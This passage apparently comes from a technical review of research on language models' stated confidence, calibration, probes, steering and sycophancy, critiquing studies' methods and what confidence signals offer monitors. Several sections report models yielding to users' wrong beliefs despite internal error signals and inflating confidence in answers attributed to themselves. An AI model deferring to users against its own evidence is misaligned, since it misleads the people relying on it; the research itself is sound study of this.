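Zhang and colleagues attribute much of the weak correlation to how little the scores varied. Small base models often gave scores around 8 or 10 whatever the question, and assistants also tended to give high scores. A monitor that uses only these scores can't distinguish two answers with the same score, even if the model's internal states were very different.

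Take 1,000 answers of which 800 are right, as with Models A and B. Suppose a model states 9 out of 10 for 950 of them and a lower score for the other 50, and that all 50 are wrong. This is the best use that the model could make of 50 exceptions. Even so, three quarters of the 200 wrong answers are tied with every right one, and a tie counts as half a win, so the AUROC is only

$$0.25 \times 1 + 0.75 \times 0.5 = 0.625.$$

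A monitor that could check 200 answers would catch the 50 exceptions. It would have to pick its other 150 checks at random from the 950 answers scored 9, and as with Model A, relabelling can't help. Those checks would find about 24 more errors and miss about 126.

Ties between scores cause the problem, not high scores themselves. Model B uses only 95% and 99%, but its scores separate correct answers from incorrect ones perfectly. On a scale of whole numbers from 0 to 10, however, scores bunched near the top often tie because few values are available there.

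Differences between model versions fit this explanation. The standard deviation of stated scores was 1.23 points for the 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 base model and 0.71 for its Qwen3 successor. Across the versions compared, the average correlation between stated scores and token probability fell from 0.340 to 0.218. In a regression on 363 combinations of task, model and prompt, a wider spread of scores was also associated with higher correlation, but it was more strongly associated with a larger distance between the two signals. Varied scores can therefore rank answers better and still be on the wrong scale.

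The correlation is weak partly because the assistants' token probabilities were often close to 1, which leaves little variation for any other signal to correlate with. Two signals that each fall in a narrow range will correlate weakly even if each contains some useful information.

A small test with GPT-4.1 nano suggests that a model's stated confidence contains some information about whether its answer is correct. The researchers sampled 16 answers to each question and chose the final answer by vote. A plain majority vote was right 73.1% of the time. Accuracy rose to 75.3% when votes were weighted by the model's choice of three confidence labels, and to 78.3% when they were weighted by its confidence scores from 0 to 10.

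### Praise, criticism and irrelevant remarks

Zhang and colleagues also tested whether a remark at the start of the prompt changes stated confidence. They tried criticism of the model's earlier work, praise ("Your last answer was perfect"), and irrelevant remarks such as "Yesterday I talked to my toaster about philosophy." In another version, they asked the model to make its confidence reflect its token probabilities. The table shows averages over three models and eight tasks.

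| Addition to the prompt | Mean stated confidence (0 to 10) | Correlation with token probability |
|---|---|---|
| None | 8.43 | 0.266 |
| Criticism | 8.61 | 0.146 |
| Praise | 8.81 | 0.130 |
| Irrelevant remark | 8.65 | 0.178 |
| Request to reflect token probabilities | 8.40 | 0.223 |

All three kinds of remark raised stated confidence and weakened its link to token probability. Asking the model to reflect token probabilities did not significantly change either.

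The researchers conclude that tone can inflate confidence, but their results for irrelevant remarks make this doubtful. Confidence rose by 0.23 points after a remark about a toaster and by 0.18 after an insult, so the rise after an insult may have nothing to do with the insult. Praise raised confidence by 0.38 points, about 0.15 points (1.5 percentage points) more than the toaster remark, and the praise itself might explain that difference. But the researchers compared each kind of remark with no remark, not with the irrelevant ones, so even that difference could be noise.

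The remarks came before worked examples that only base models received, so the three models appear to be base versions. If so, a reward model can't have caused these shifts, because base models aren't trained on human approval. None of the remarks gave an opinion about the answer, so the experiment doesn't test what happens when a user states a belief. It shows that an experiment on audience effects needs an irrelevant remark as a control, because almost any extra text may change the number.

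### Separate probes for accuracy and confidence

A model's stated confidence could be unreliable because the model has no good estimate of its own accuracy, or because it has a good estimate that the stated number doesn't reflect. Miao and Ungar (2026), in *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, argue for the second explanation. They studied Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 7B and Mistral 7B on questions from MATH (competition problems), MMLU, TriviaQA and TruthfulQA.

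For the accuracy probe, they asked a model to solve each problem and recorded its activations at the end of the prompt, before it had written anything. They also had it attempt the problem 50 times and noted the share of attempts that were right. They then fitted a ridge regression, which chooses weights $w$ and a constant $b$ to minimize

$$\sum_q \bigl(y_q - w \cdot h_q - b\bigr)^2 + \lambda \lVert w \rVert^2,$$

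where $h_q$ is the list of activations for question $q$ and $y_q$ is the share of right attempts. The last term penalizes large weights, which keeps the probe from fitting noise. For the confidence probe, the prompt asked the model to rate from 0 to 100 how sure it was that it could solve the problem, without solving it. The probe then learned to predict that rating from the activations.

Both probes worked on new questions. The accuracy probe explained up to 55% of the variation in accuracy, and the confidence probe up to 85% of the variation in stated confidence. Each probe's weights define a direction in activation space. The cosine between two directions is 1 if they are the same, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite. The cosine between the two probes stayed below 0.04 at every layer. Miao and Ungar take this to mean that the model stores accuracy and stated confidence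 separately, so poor calibration is a failure to read out information the model already contains.

Miao and Ungar also defined the directions more simply, by subtracting the average activations for low-accuracy questions from the average for high-accuracy ones, and likewise for confidence. The cosine between these directions rose to +0.26 under the rating prompt but fell as low as −0.63 under a joint prompt, where the model had to rate its confidence and solve the problem in one response. They call this the "reasoning contamination effect" and suggest that effort on a hard problem gets mistaken for confidence.

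The name doesn't fit what was measured. The joint prompt asks for the rating first and the solution second, and the activations come from the end of the prompt, before the model has produced either, so no written reasoning could have contaminated them. The request to solve the problem may have changed how the model represented it, but that is a different effect.

These cosines all come from one model, the 7-billion-parameter base version of Qwen2.5. They also depend on the method used to compute the directions. The confidence and accuracy directions were almost at right angles when computed with ridge regression, but partly aligned when computed as differences between averages.

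### Right angles don't mean unrelated

A chart of people's heights and weights has its axes at right angles, even though taller people tend to weigh more. The angle is part of how the chart is drawn and doesn't show whether height and weight are correlated.

The same is true of probes. Let $u$ and $v$ be the directions of two probes, each scaled to length 1, and let $\Sigma$ be the covariance matrix of the activations, which records how they vary together. The cosine between the directions is $u^\top v$, while the correlation between the probes' readings is

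$$\rho = \frac{u^\top \Sigma v}{\sqrt{(u^\top \Sigma u)(v^\top \Sigma v)}}.$$

The two are guaranteed to match only if the activations vary equally and independently in every direction. Suppose there are just two activations, and

$$u = \begin{pmatrix}1\\0\end{pmatrix},\qquad v = \begin{pmatrix}0\\1\end{pmatrix},\qquad \Sigma = \begin{pmatrix}1 & 0.8\\ 0.8 & 1\end{pmatrix}.$$

The cosine between the two directions is 0, but the correlation between their readings is 0.8, so either reading can be used to predict the other fairly well. A cosine below 0.04 therefore doesn't by itself show that a model's stated confidence is unrelated to its accuracy.

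In an appendix, Miao and Ungar looked for ten directions for each property instead of one. Their comparison of the angles between these larger sets has the same flaw, but they also tested the readings themselves. The strongest correlation they found between any combination of accuracy readings and any combination of confidence readings was 0.40, and in most layers it was between 0.23 and 0.36. The accuracy directions explained at most 5.6% of the variation in stated confidence. When these directions were removed from the activations, the confidence probe kept 96% to 99% of its explanatory power.

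These results are better evidence of separation than the cosine is. They suggest that stated confidence depends mostly on something other than what the accuracy probe detects, though the two overlap a little. But the model rated problems it hadn't tried to solve, so it had no answer to evaluate. Confidence in an answer already given could work differently.

### Steering stated confidence towards a probe's estimate

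Miao and Ungar used the two signals to improve calibration. To find a way to control the stated confidence, they asked each question with 11 versions of the rating prompt. In one version, they told the model to assume it was probably wrong. In others, they told it to be moderately cautious or to trust its own reasoning, and in one they added no instruction. For each question, they took the average activations when the model stated more than 75% confidence and subtracted the average when it stated less than 25%. They then averaged these differences over all questions to get the steering vector $v$.

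While the model writes its rating, the researchers add a multiple of this vector to its activations $h$:

$$\tilde h = h + \alpha \hat v,$$

where $\hat v$ is the vector rescaled to the typical size of the activations and $\alpha$ sets the strength. On MATH, Mistral's average stated confidence went from 65% without steering to 99% at $\alpha = 0.75$ and 23% at $\alpha = -0.75$. Qwen2.5 moved less on some sets, from 61% to 68% and 46% on TriviaQA. A vector computed from MATH also worked on the other question sets, and vectors from base models worked on their assistant versions.

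Steering shows that this direction can change the stated number, which a probe alone could not show. But the direction may represent being told to sound cautious as much as doubt about the problem, because the instructions change within each comparison while the question stays the same.

For calibration, the researchers used the accuracy probe to estimate the chance that the model would solve a given problem. They corrected this estimate using graded questions, then looked up the value of $\alpha$ at which the model's average stated confidence matched it. They averaged 50 ratings for each problem and compared the average with the share of 50 attempts that were right. The table gives their results on MATH.

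| Model | ECE before | ECE after | Average error before | Average error after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.149 | 0.037 | 0.202 | 0.105 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.351 | 0.033 | 0.400 | 0.093 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.360 | 0.107 | 0.369 | 0.118 |

ECE fell by a factor of between 3.4 and 10.6, a wider range than the paper's claim of four to seven. The average error, which is the gap between stated confidence and accuracy on each problem, also fell for every model.

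The improvement comes mostly from the probe, because steering only makes the model state the probe's estimate. Anyone who can steer a model can also read its activations, so they could use the estimate directly. The comparison also favours the new method because it learned from graded questions, which were not used to adjust the raw stated confidence. The models seem to have solved at most about a third of the problems, so replacing every rating with a lower number would also have reduced ECE a great deal.

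### What a successful probe shows

A probe that predicts a model's accuracy is not enough to show that the model fails to express knowledge it has. The probe learns from graded answers that the model doesn't receive. Suppose a model usually fails at geometry, and its activations reveal that a problem is about geometry. The probe would learn to predict failure on those problems. The activations contain the topic, but the link between geometry and failure may exist only in the probe.

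Problem difficulty could explain part of Miao and Ungar's result. MATH problems range from easy to very hard, and their accuracy probe reads activations before the model attempts a solution, so it may be detecting which problems are hard for the model rather than any estimate the model has of its own chances. Such a probe could still be useful, but its success wouldn't show that the model has an estimate that it doesn't express.

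*Cognitive Dissonance* (Liu, Casper and colleagues, 2023) had already questioned that reading. It compared probes with direct answers from GPT2-XL and GPT-J, two small models that are now far out of date. For example, when asked "Is Sting a police officer?", a model can give "yes" a high probability while a probe on its activations favours "no". Some researchers had described such cases as lying.

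Liu and colleagues sorted the disagreements between probe and model by how confident each was. A disagreement would look like deception if the probe was confidently right and the model confidently wrong. Such cases were rare on BoolQ and SciQ. They were more common on CREAK, a set of true and false claims, but there the probe also made many errors, and the models' direct answers were barely better than chance. Most disagreements came from either the probe or the model being unsure. The probes did better overall largely because they were better calibrated on uncertain questions, not because they had many more confident right answers.

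Probes and direct answers also did well on different questions. GPT-J got 84.1% right on SciQ when asked directly, and the probe got 88.6%, but a weighted average of the two got 90.5%. The probe therefore didn't capture everything the model used to answer. Training also affected which method did better. After Liu and colleagues fine-tuned GPT2-XL on question-and-answer pairs, its direct answers beat the probe on two of the three datasets.

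A probe can find a feature that the model doesn't use. Researchers can test whether the model uses a feature by changing the activations and seeing whether the output changes.

### Confidence stored just after the answer

Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026), in *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, ran many such tests, mainly on Gemma 3 27B. They showed the model a TriviaQA question with its own earlier answer and asked it to choose one of ten confidence levels. Its stated confidence had an ECE of 0.12 and an AUROC of 0.71, so it was a moderately good guide to correctness.

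Researchers wanted to know whether the model works out its confidence only when asked or has already done so while answering. They could test this because a language model processes text from left to right, so its activations at any point can depend on earlier words but not on later ones. In the prompt, a line break comes after the answer and before the request for confidence. If the activations at the line break contain an estimate of confidence, the model must have formed it before the request.

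Adding a high-confidence or low-confidence direction at the line break raised or lowered the stated confidence, most strongly at layers 21 to 25. At the final colon, where the model is about to state its confidence, the effect was strongest at layers 30 to 35. Adding either direction at the token immediately after the line break had no effect. The confidence estimate therefore seems to form at the line break and reach the end of the prompt several layers later.

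In a stronger test, the researchers took the activations at the line break from a question with low stated confidence and put them into the processing of a question with high stated confidence. The model then stated lower confidence in the second answer, although the question and answer hadn't changed. Swaps in the other direction raised stated confidence. Swaps between questions with similar confidence had much less effect, so the change wasn't just a result of disturbing the model.

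The researchers also blocked the model from using particular parts of the text. With a very short prompt, blocking the final colon's access to the line break changed the first token of the stated confidence in about 21% of cases. Blocking its access to the question and answer changed that token in about 10%, no more than blocking an unimportant token did. The model therefore didn't seem to reassess the answer at the last moment. But blocking the line break left the first token unchanged in most cases, and it had no effect with the longer prompt, perhaps because the information could travel through other tokens. Kumaran and colleagues describe stored confidence as the main but not the only route to the stated number.

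The stored estimate also contains information beyond the token probabilities. Six measures based on token probabilities together explained 10% of the variation in stated confidence, and activations at the line break explained another 38%. This may be why Zhang and colleagues found such weak correlations. Stated confidence can depend on an internal signal but only weakly on the one they measured.

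A probe can also mislead by finding information that the model doesn't use. In these experiments, probes could read both correctness and stated confidence at the token after the line break, but changing the activations there had no effect, so the model wasn't using that information to state its confidence.

Versions of these experiments with a numerical scale, with maths and MMLU questions, and with Qwen 2.5 7B gave similar results. The results also largely held in Magistral Small, a reasoning model. They weaken the idea that the stated number has no real connection to the model's internal processing. They don't directly contradict Miao and Ungar, because a stored estimate can be wrong, and because their model was rating problems it hadn't yet answered.

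### Confidence and the decision to abstain

If confidence is part of how a model works, it should affect more than the number the model states. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) studied how confidence affects whether a model declines to answer. They converted 1,000 SimpleQA questions to four-option multiple choice and tested GPT-4o, Gemma 3 27B, a DeepSeek model and a Qwen model.

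GPT-4o first had to choose one of the four options, and it got 63.7% of the questions right. The researchers recorded the probability of its choice, rescaled to improve calibration. They then asked the questions again with abstaining as a fifth option, which GPT-4o chose 56.6% of the time. Its earlier confidence predicted when it would abstain far better than the question's difficulty or its topic and wording did. At about 77% confidence, it was equally likely to answer and to abstain.

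But GPT-4o used this signal inefficiently. It answered 43.4% of the questions the second time, and its accuracy on those rose only to 69.1%. On a separate set of questions, its rescaled probabilities had an AUROC of 0.90. With discrimination that good, at least 81% of the most confident 43.4% of its original answers would have been right. A monitor applying a cut-off to the probabilities would have selected answers much better than the model did by abstaining.

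The causal evidence comes from steering Gemma. Abstention fell from 66.5% with the strongest push towards low confidence to 7.0% with the strongest push towards high confidence. This large effect is less surprising given how the researchers built the steering vector. They contrasted questions by the probability of the best answer minus the probability of abstaining, so the vector partly represents the choice to answer. They also estimate that changes in confidence mediated 67% of the effect, but they measured confidence using the same two probabilities. Gemma always picked the most likely option, so this is close to measuring whether it abstained.

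The results for stated confidence avoid this problem. Each model rated its chosen answer in a separate pass, before abstaining was an option. This rating was worse than the rescaled probabilities at distinguishing right answers from wrong ones. But in all four models, it helped predict when the model would abstain, even after the researchers accounted for the probabilities. The two signals correlated at only about 0.3 to 0.4, and each contributed something to the prediction that the other lacked.

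The researchers trained probes on Gemma's activations just before the answer. The probes explained 39% of the variation in stated confidence and 58% in the rescaled probabilities. Most of the variation they explained in each signal was independent of the other signal. Kumaran and colleagues suggest that both signals partly reflect a richer internal estimate. This is again an inference from probes, though the steering vector also acted at this position.

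A richer estimate is not necessarily more accurate. The researchers trained a probe on the same activations to predict whether Gemma's answer was right. Its AUROC was 0.59, slightly below the 0.62 of the rescaled probabilities. On these questions, the activations before the answer held no extra information about correctness that a linear probe could find.

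## The same answer attributed to the model or to the user

Kumaran and colleagues had models rate their own answers. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues tested whether a model's confidence in an answer depends on who appears to have given it. They showed six assistant models MMLU questions with one of the four options given as the answer. In one version, the option appeared in the assistant's turn, as if the model had chosen it. In the other, it appeared in the user's message, below the question. In both versions, they then asked the model how confident it was that the answer was correct.

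They repeated this for all four options and measured confidence in three ways: P(True), a percentage, and one of seven phrases from "very low" to "very high", which they converted to a number from 0 to 1. The table shows the increase in confidence, in percentage points, when the answer appeared in the assistant's turn instead of the user's.

| Model | P(True) | Percentage | Phrase |
|---|---|---|---|
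| Llama 3.1 8B | 13.4 | 8.1 | 23.7 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 11.0 | 1.5 | 2.5 |
| Qwen3 4B | 16.4 | 19.5 | 41.6 |
| Qwen3 30B | 7.0 | 35.4 | 46.1 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 31.2 | 12.1 | 27.3 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 15.8 | 32.1 | 19.8 |
| Average of the six | 15.8 | 18.1 | 26.8 |
| GPT-5.2 | 7.6 | 11.2 | 22.2 |

The difference was positive for every model and method, ranging from 1.5 to 46.1 points. GPT-5.2, the only commercial model in the study, showed a smaller effect than the average of the other six. The effect also appeared on school maths problems, on TruthfulQA and on MMLU questions without listed options, where the averages were between 7.5 and 19.6 points.

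The researchers call this an ownership bias. They suggest that a model implicitly trusts its own answers, on the assumption that it would have answered differently if it hadn't been confident. But the researchers put every option in the assistant's turn, so the models hadn't chosen most of these answers. The wording also changed with the position. The request for a percentage referred to "your answer" in one version and "the answer" in the other, so the experiment doesn't separate the effect of wording from the effect of position.

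Some extra confidence in a model's own answers could be reasonable in ordinary use. These assistants got between 58% and 83% of MMLU questions right, so an answer that one of them actually chose is much more likely to be right than an option picked at random. In the experiment, however, whether an answer was attributed to the model or to the user had no bearing on whether it was right. The same bias may have raised the confidence that Michael and colleagues measured on HaluEval, because their prompt told models that the supplied answers were their own.

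### Moving the answer to the user's turn

Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues use the bias to improve calibration. After the model has answered, they put the question and the answer together in a user message and ask how likely the answer is to be right. This needs no retraining and works with models that expose only text. It reduced average ECE by 0.098 for P(True), 0.179 for percentages and 0.261 for phrases.

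The models were still overconfident afterwards. Only one option in four is right, so average confidence should have been 25%. It ranged from 50% to 79% in the assistant's turn, depending on the method, and from 34% to 61% in the user's turn.

For percentages, the fall in ECE (0.179) was almost equal to the fall in average confidence (0.181), as it would be if the models had simply lowered every number. The ECE results therefore don't show that the remedy would help a monitor find errors, and the researchers didn't measure AUROC. The models gave one group of wrong options confidence near 0% in the user's turn but up to 60% in the assistant's, which hints that the remedy might help. But for most options, the change in confidence looked similar whether the option was right or wrong.

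### A displayed answer and a stated belief

The ownership bias seems to conflict with sycophancy. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues point out that if models simply favoured whatever came from the user, they should have been more confident in the answers in the user's turn. Yet models often give up correct answers when a user disagrees, as Naveed and Fain found in simulated conversations.

A likely explanation is that showing a model an answer differs from telling it that the user believes the answer. In the ownership experiment, the user's message contained a question "with answer" but didn't say that anyone believed the answer. The model could therefore doubt it without contradicting anyone, whereas a user who writes "I believe the answer is C" has taken a position. The tasks also differ, because the ownership experiment asked for confidence in a single answer, while a user who objects usually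 makes the model choose between two.

Guo, Yan and colleagues (2026) come closest to testing this explanation in *It's Not Always Sycophancy*. They had a model answer a multiple-choice question, then offered it a new option and asked for a final decision between the two. The new option always came in the user's turn, but its wording varied. In the neutral version, the user asked the model to consider the alternative. In the assertive version, the user said "I believe the correct answer is" the new option. In the authoritative version, the user attributed it to an attending physician or a panel of senior economists. Models were generally more likely to switch with the assertive version than the neutral one, and most likely with the authoritative one. So the commitment expressed to an option affects switching even when the option and its place in the conversation stay the same.

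The user's stated confidence seems to matter less. In *Accounting for Sycophancy in Language Model Uncertainty Estimation*, Sicilia, Inan and Alikhani (2024) added wrong suggestions to difficult reasoning and knowledge questions, some with the statement "I am about 80% sure I am correct" and others with the same statement at 20%. The accuracy of the three models they tested on these questions fell by 9 to 20 percentage points with the 80% version and by 7 to 17 points with the 20% version.

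The same researchers also asked models to forecast how conversations would end, such as whether a negotiation would lead to a deal. A user who is only 20% sure there will be a deal is in effect predicting that there won't be one. But wrong suggestions made with 20% confidence lowered accuracy on these forecasts by 17 to 48 points. The models seem to have responded mainly to the suggestion and very little to the stated confidence.

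Neither experiment fully tests the explanation, because neither varied both the turn containing the answer and whether a statement of belief came with it. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues varied the first, and Guo and colleagues varied the second. A full test would put the same answer in the assistant's turn or the user's turn, with and without a statement of belief, and measure the model's confidence in all four cases. If the explanation is right, a statement of belief should raise the model's confidence in the user's answer, perhaps above its confidence in its own.

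### When a user's view is evidence

A model that changes its confidence after a user disagrees isn't necessarily being sycophantic, because the user may have relevant knowledge. How much its confidence should change depends on how reliable the user is.

Suppose a model is 70% sure that the answer to a yes-no question is yes. A user who is right 60% of the time on such questions says no. The user had a 40% chance of saying no if the answer is yes, and a 60% chance if the answer is no. Bayes' rule gives

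$$P(\text{yes} \mid \text{user says no}) = \frac{0.7 \times 0.4}{0.7 \times 0.4 + 0.3 \times 0.6} = \frac{0.28}{0.46} \approx 0.61.$$

The model should become slightly less confident but keep its answer. The next table shows what it should report when users of different reliability disagree with it.

| How often the user is right | Confidence in "yes" after the user says no |
|---|---|
| 50% | 70% |
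| 60% | 61% |
| 70% | 50% |
| 80% | 37% |
| 90% | 21% |

If the model reports 20% after being told the view of the user who is right 60% of the time, it has lowered its confidence far more than the evidence justifies. A drop to 20% would be right only if the user were right about 90% of the time. The user's view justifies 9 points of the 50-point drop and doesn't explain the other 41.

This calculation assumes that the user's mistakes are independent of the model's. If both rely on the same misleading web page, their agreement or disagreement is weaker evidence. The calculation also can't show what caused the extra 41 points. They may be an audience effect, or the model may give too much weight to anyone's opinion, not just the user's.

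### BASIL's three conditions

To separate these two possibilities, Atwell, Heydari and colleagues (2025) asked models in *BASIL* for the probability of an outcome under three conditions. The abstract condition gave some evidence but nobody's opinion. The third-party condition added that a named person believed the outcome would occur, with the name drawn at random from a list of common first names. The user condition replaced the name with "I". The questions asked how an unfinished conversation would end, whether an action was moral and whether a behaviour was acceptable in a particular country.

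The researchers measured changes in log-odds, which are $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$ for a probability $p$. This scale suits the problem because, on a yes-no question, a user who is right with probability $u$ should move the log-odds by the same amount,

$$\ln\frac{u}{1-u},$$

whatever the model believed before. For a user who is right 60% of the time, the shift is 0.41. The last column of the table, which is not from the paper, uses this formula to show how reliable a user would have to be to justify the average total shift.

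| Model | No opinion to third party | Third party to user | Total | User reliability that would justify the total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | −0.04 | 1.16 | 1.16 | 76% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | −0.08 | 0.62 | 0.55 | 63% |
| Mistral 7B | 0.26 | 0.35 | 0.64 | 65% |
| Phi-4 | 0.18 | 0.20 | 0.29 | 57% |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.32 | 0.08 | 0.40 | 60% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.08 | 0.07 | 0.15 | 54% |

(The paper's figures for the two steps don't always add up to its total.)

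All six models moved further towards an opinion when it was the user's than when it was a stranger's. The extra shift would take a probability from 50% to 76% for the smallest Llama model, but only from 50% to 52% for GPT-4o mini and Claude Haiku 4.5. Most of GPT-4o mini's shift also occurred when a stranger held the opinion, but a simple before-and-after test would have counted all of it as sycophancy.

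The third-party condition is a better control than the irrelevant remarks in Zhang and colleagues' experiment on tone because it keeps the opinion and changes only its source. But the shift from third party to user is an audience effect only if the user is no more reliable than the third party, and a real user may know more about their own situation. BASIL also doesn't establish whether the total shifts were too large, since it didn't measure how often users are right. GPT-4o mini's average shift would be appropriate if users were right 60% of the time.

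### BASIL's test of rationality

Atwell and colleagues also tested whether a user's opinion makes models less consistent with Bayes' rule. They asked each model how likely an outcome $X$ was before any evidence, and how likely some piece of evidence $E$ would be if $X$ were true or false. From these replies they calculated what the model should believe after seeing the evidence:

$$P^*(X \mid E) = \frac{P(E \mid X)\,P(X)}{P(E \mid X)\,P(X) + P(E \mid \neg X)\,(1 - P(X))}.$$

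They compared this with the probability the model stated, with and without the user's opinion. This method needs no correct answers, so it can be used for moral questions.

When a model had already moved too far towards the outcome, moving further to match the user necessarily increased its error. The user's opinion usually reduced the error of a model that had moved too little, and the researchers describe this improvement as being right for the wrong reason.

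A more serious limitation is that $E$ is the extra fact in the prompt, such as the country, and doesn't include the user's opinion. The formula therefore gives that opinion no weight. If a model moved from the correct 70% to 61% because of the opinion of a user who is right 60% of the time, this measure would count the change as an error.

The researchers also fine-tuned Llama 3.2 1B on the model's own most consistent probabilities, using the same target in all three conditions. The shift from third party to user fell from 1.16 to 0.12, but the shift from no opinion to third party rose from −0.04 to 0.66, so the total fell only from 1.16 to 0.78. After fine-tuning, the model responded almost the same way to the user's opinion as to a third party's, but both still shifted it substantially.

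### Correcting confidence for the user's suggestion

A developer can also leave the model alone and correct its confidence afterwards. Sicilia and colleagues, who describe their work as the first study of sycophancy and uncertainty estimation together, proposed a method of this kind called SyRoUP. It extends Platt scaling, a standard way of turning a raw confidence signal $Z$ into a probability by fitting two numbers, $\alpha$ and $\beta$, to graded answers:

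$$\ln\frac{\hat P}{1 - \hat P} = \alpha Z + \beta.$$

SyRoUP fits a separate slope and constant for each kind of user behaviour. The user may make no suggestion, make one without stating confidence, or make one and claim to be 20% or 80% sure.

Suppose a model gives its answers a token probability of 90% whether or not they repeat a user's suggestion, but is right 85% of the time when the user suggests nothing and 60% of the time when it agrees with a suggestion. A single correction to the token probability would give both groups of answers the same new probability. SyRoUP could give them different probabilities because it takes into account whether the user made a suggestion, although its categories don't distinguish answers that agree with the suggestion from those that don't. This makes it more useful to a monitor than ordinary recalibration, which adjusts the probabilities but leaves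 the answers ranked in the same order.

The gains were modest. For forecasts about conversations, Platt scaling of token probabilities did slightly worse than always predicting the model's average accuracy. SyRoUP explained 5% of the variation in correctness, but only when the simulated users were calibrated, meaning those who claimed to be 80% sure were right 80% of the time. When half of all suggestions were right regardless of the users' stated confidence, the explained variation was close to zero, and SyRoUP did worse than Platt scaling with two of the three signals. The models, including Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2 72B, are now old, and the method still needs testing on real users, who may not be calibrated.

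### Uncertain models yield more

These studies measure how far models move but not why. One explanation is that models give way when they don't know the answer. Guo and colleagues tested this by measuring a model's uncertainty before anyone challenged it. They asked six open-weight models the same ten-option question 100 times, and GPT-5.4 50 times, then calculated the entropy of the answers,

$$H = -\sum_a \hat p(a)\,\log_2 \hat p(a),$$

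where $\hat p(a)$ is the share of samples that chose option $a$. As with semantic entropy, 0 means that the model always gives the same answer. An even split among four options gives 2 bits.

They then reduced the question to four options, recorded the model's choice, and offered a fifth option that was always wrong. The table gives the average share of questions on which the seven models switched under the neutral wording.

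| Questions | All | Same answer every time | Answers varied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical diagnosis | 31.3% | 29.0% | 39.6% |
| Medical treatment | 26.6% | 24.5% | 35.1% |
| Economics | 12.6% | 10.1% | 37.6% |
| Business | 19.2% | 16.2% | 29.9% |

Models were more likely to switch when their earlier answers had varied. The strongest cases were on the economics questions, where the fitted switch rate rose from about 10% to nearly 100% for Llama 3.3 70B and from about 25% to nearly 100% for Qwen 2.5 32B as the entropy of those answers approached 2 bits. Olmo 3.1 32B showed no such rise on the business questions, and Granite 4.1 30B showed almost none on diagnosis.

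The near-100% switch rates apply to few questions. Judging from Llama's switch rates, its answers varied on only about 4% of the economics questions, and about two thirds of its switches there came from questions it had answered the same way every time. Leaving out the uncertain questions lowers the average switch rate by only two or three percentage points. Uncertainty clearly makes yielding more likely, but it doesn't explain most of the yielding in this experiment.

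It is also partly what Bayes' rule requires. If a model is 55% sure of its answer to a yes-no question and a user who is right 60% of the time disagrees, the model should switch, because its confidence in its first answer would fall to 45%. If it is 97% sure, it should switch only for a user who is right more than 97% of the time. A model should also switch more readily to a more plausible alternative, and Guo and colleagues found that models were more likely to switch to wrong options they had often chosen in the earlier sampling.

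The paper calls switches at zero entropy "pure sycophancy". That label is doubtful for the figures in the table, because the neutral prompt contains no user belief to agree with. A request to consider another option may suggest that the first answer was wrong. A model can also give the same wrong answer every time, so some willingness to reconsider could be useful on difficult medical questions. The assertive and authoritative wordings are better evidence of deference to people. On the economics questions, they raised the switch rate at zero entropy for Mistral, Qwen and Olmo. For GPT-5.4, they mainly made a difference when the model was uncertain.

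### An error signal while the model agrees

Pandey (2026), in *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway*, argues instead that a model agrees with the user even though its activations encode that the user is wrong. The evidence concerns attention heads, the model components that carry information from earlier tokens to later ones.

Pandey gave open-weight models two kinds of prompt. In one, a user said they believed a particular name was the answer to a trivia question, rightly or wrongly, and asked the model to confirm it. In the other, the model had to judge whether a statement was true or false, and the prompt included no user opinion. For each kind, Pandey ranked the attention heads by how much their output differed between right and wrong answers.

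The two rankings largely agreed. In Gemma-2-2B, a small model with 208 heads, 13 of the top 15 heads were the same, compared with about one expected by chance. Across 12 models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters, the overlap ranged from 40% to 87%. So many of the same heads respond to a wrong answer whether or not a user has endorsed it.

Pandey then set the output of the 13 shared heads in Gemma-2-2B to zero. The model's rate of agreement with users' wrong beliefs rose from 28% to 81%, while its accuracy on true-or-false judgments moved only from 69% to 70%. This suggests that the heads help the model avoid endorsing a user's mistake, but that it can judge whether a statement is true without them.

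The result is less simple than the title suggests. If silencing the heads leaves accuracy unchanged, they can't be the model's only source of information about errors. Gemma also resisted most wrong beliefs before the intervention, and Pandey averaged the heads' responses over all the prompts, so much of the signal could come from prompts where the model disagreed with the user.

Qwen3-8B is a better test of whether the signal is present during agreement, because it agreed with every wrong belief in a held-out set. Its rankings still shared 25 of their top 34 heads. Silencing those heads reduced agreement by 61 percentage points, the opposite of the effect in Gemma. Its accuracy on true-or-false judgments was 50% both before and after, the level expected from guessing, so the lack of change doesn't show that silencing the heads left its factual ability intact.

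In two 70-billion-parameter Llama models, replacing the shared heads' output with its average barely changed the rate of agreement. Pandey attributes the result for Llama 3.1 70B to other heads performing the same function. Removing a single direction from the activations had a larger effect, raising agreement by 10.5 percentage points in Llama 3.1 70B and by 27 points in Llama 3.3 70B. Meta built both models from the same base but gave Llama 3.3 newer post-training. Llama 3.3 agreed with 3.5% of wrong beliefs, compared with 39% for Llama 3.1, but the overlap between its head rankings was almost as large. Post-training had greatly reduced sycophancy without removing the shared heads.

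Pandey also trained two smaller models directly to disagree with mistaken users. Agreement with wrong beliefs fell from 28% to 2% in Mistral 7B and from 52% to 28% in Gemma-2-2B. A probe trained on the sycophancy prompts recognized false statements about as well as before. Pandey doesn't claim that the signal is accurate enough for a deployed monitor, and the study didn't measure stated confidence.

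### How the two accounts fit together

The two accounts could both be true. Guo and colleagues found that uncertainty makes a model more likely to yield, and Pandey found that a model's internal states differ between right and wrong user beliefs. A model could have a weak error signal on questions it is unsure about and a strong one on questions it answers consistently, and a user's opinion could outweigh either. If so, the signal should weaken as entropy rises, and the model should yield more often as the signal weakens. Neither study measured both quantities on the same questions.

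This difference affects which monitoring methods could work. If a model yields because it is uncertain, sampling its answer repeatedly before the user speaks could identify the risk. If it yields despite answering consistently, sampling would give no warning, and the only things that might help are an internal signal or comparing its answer with the one it gives to a neutral prompt.

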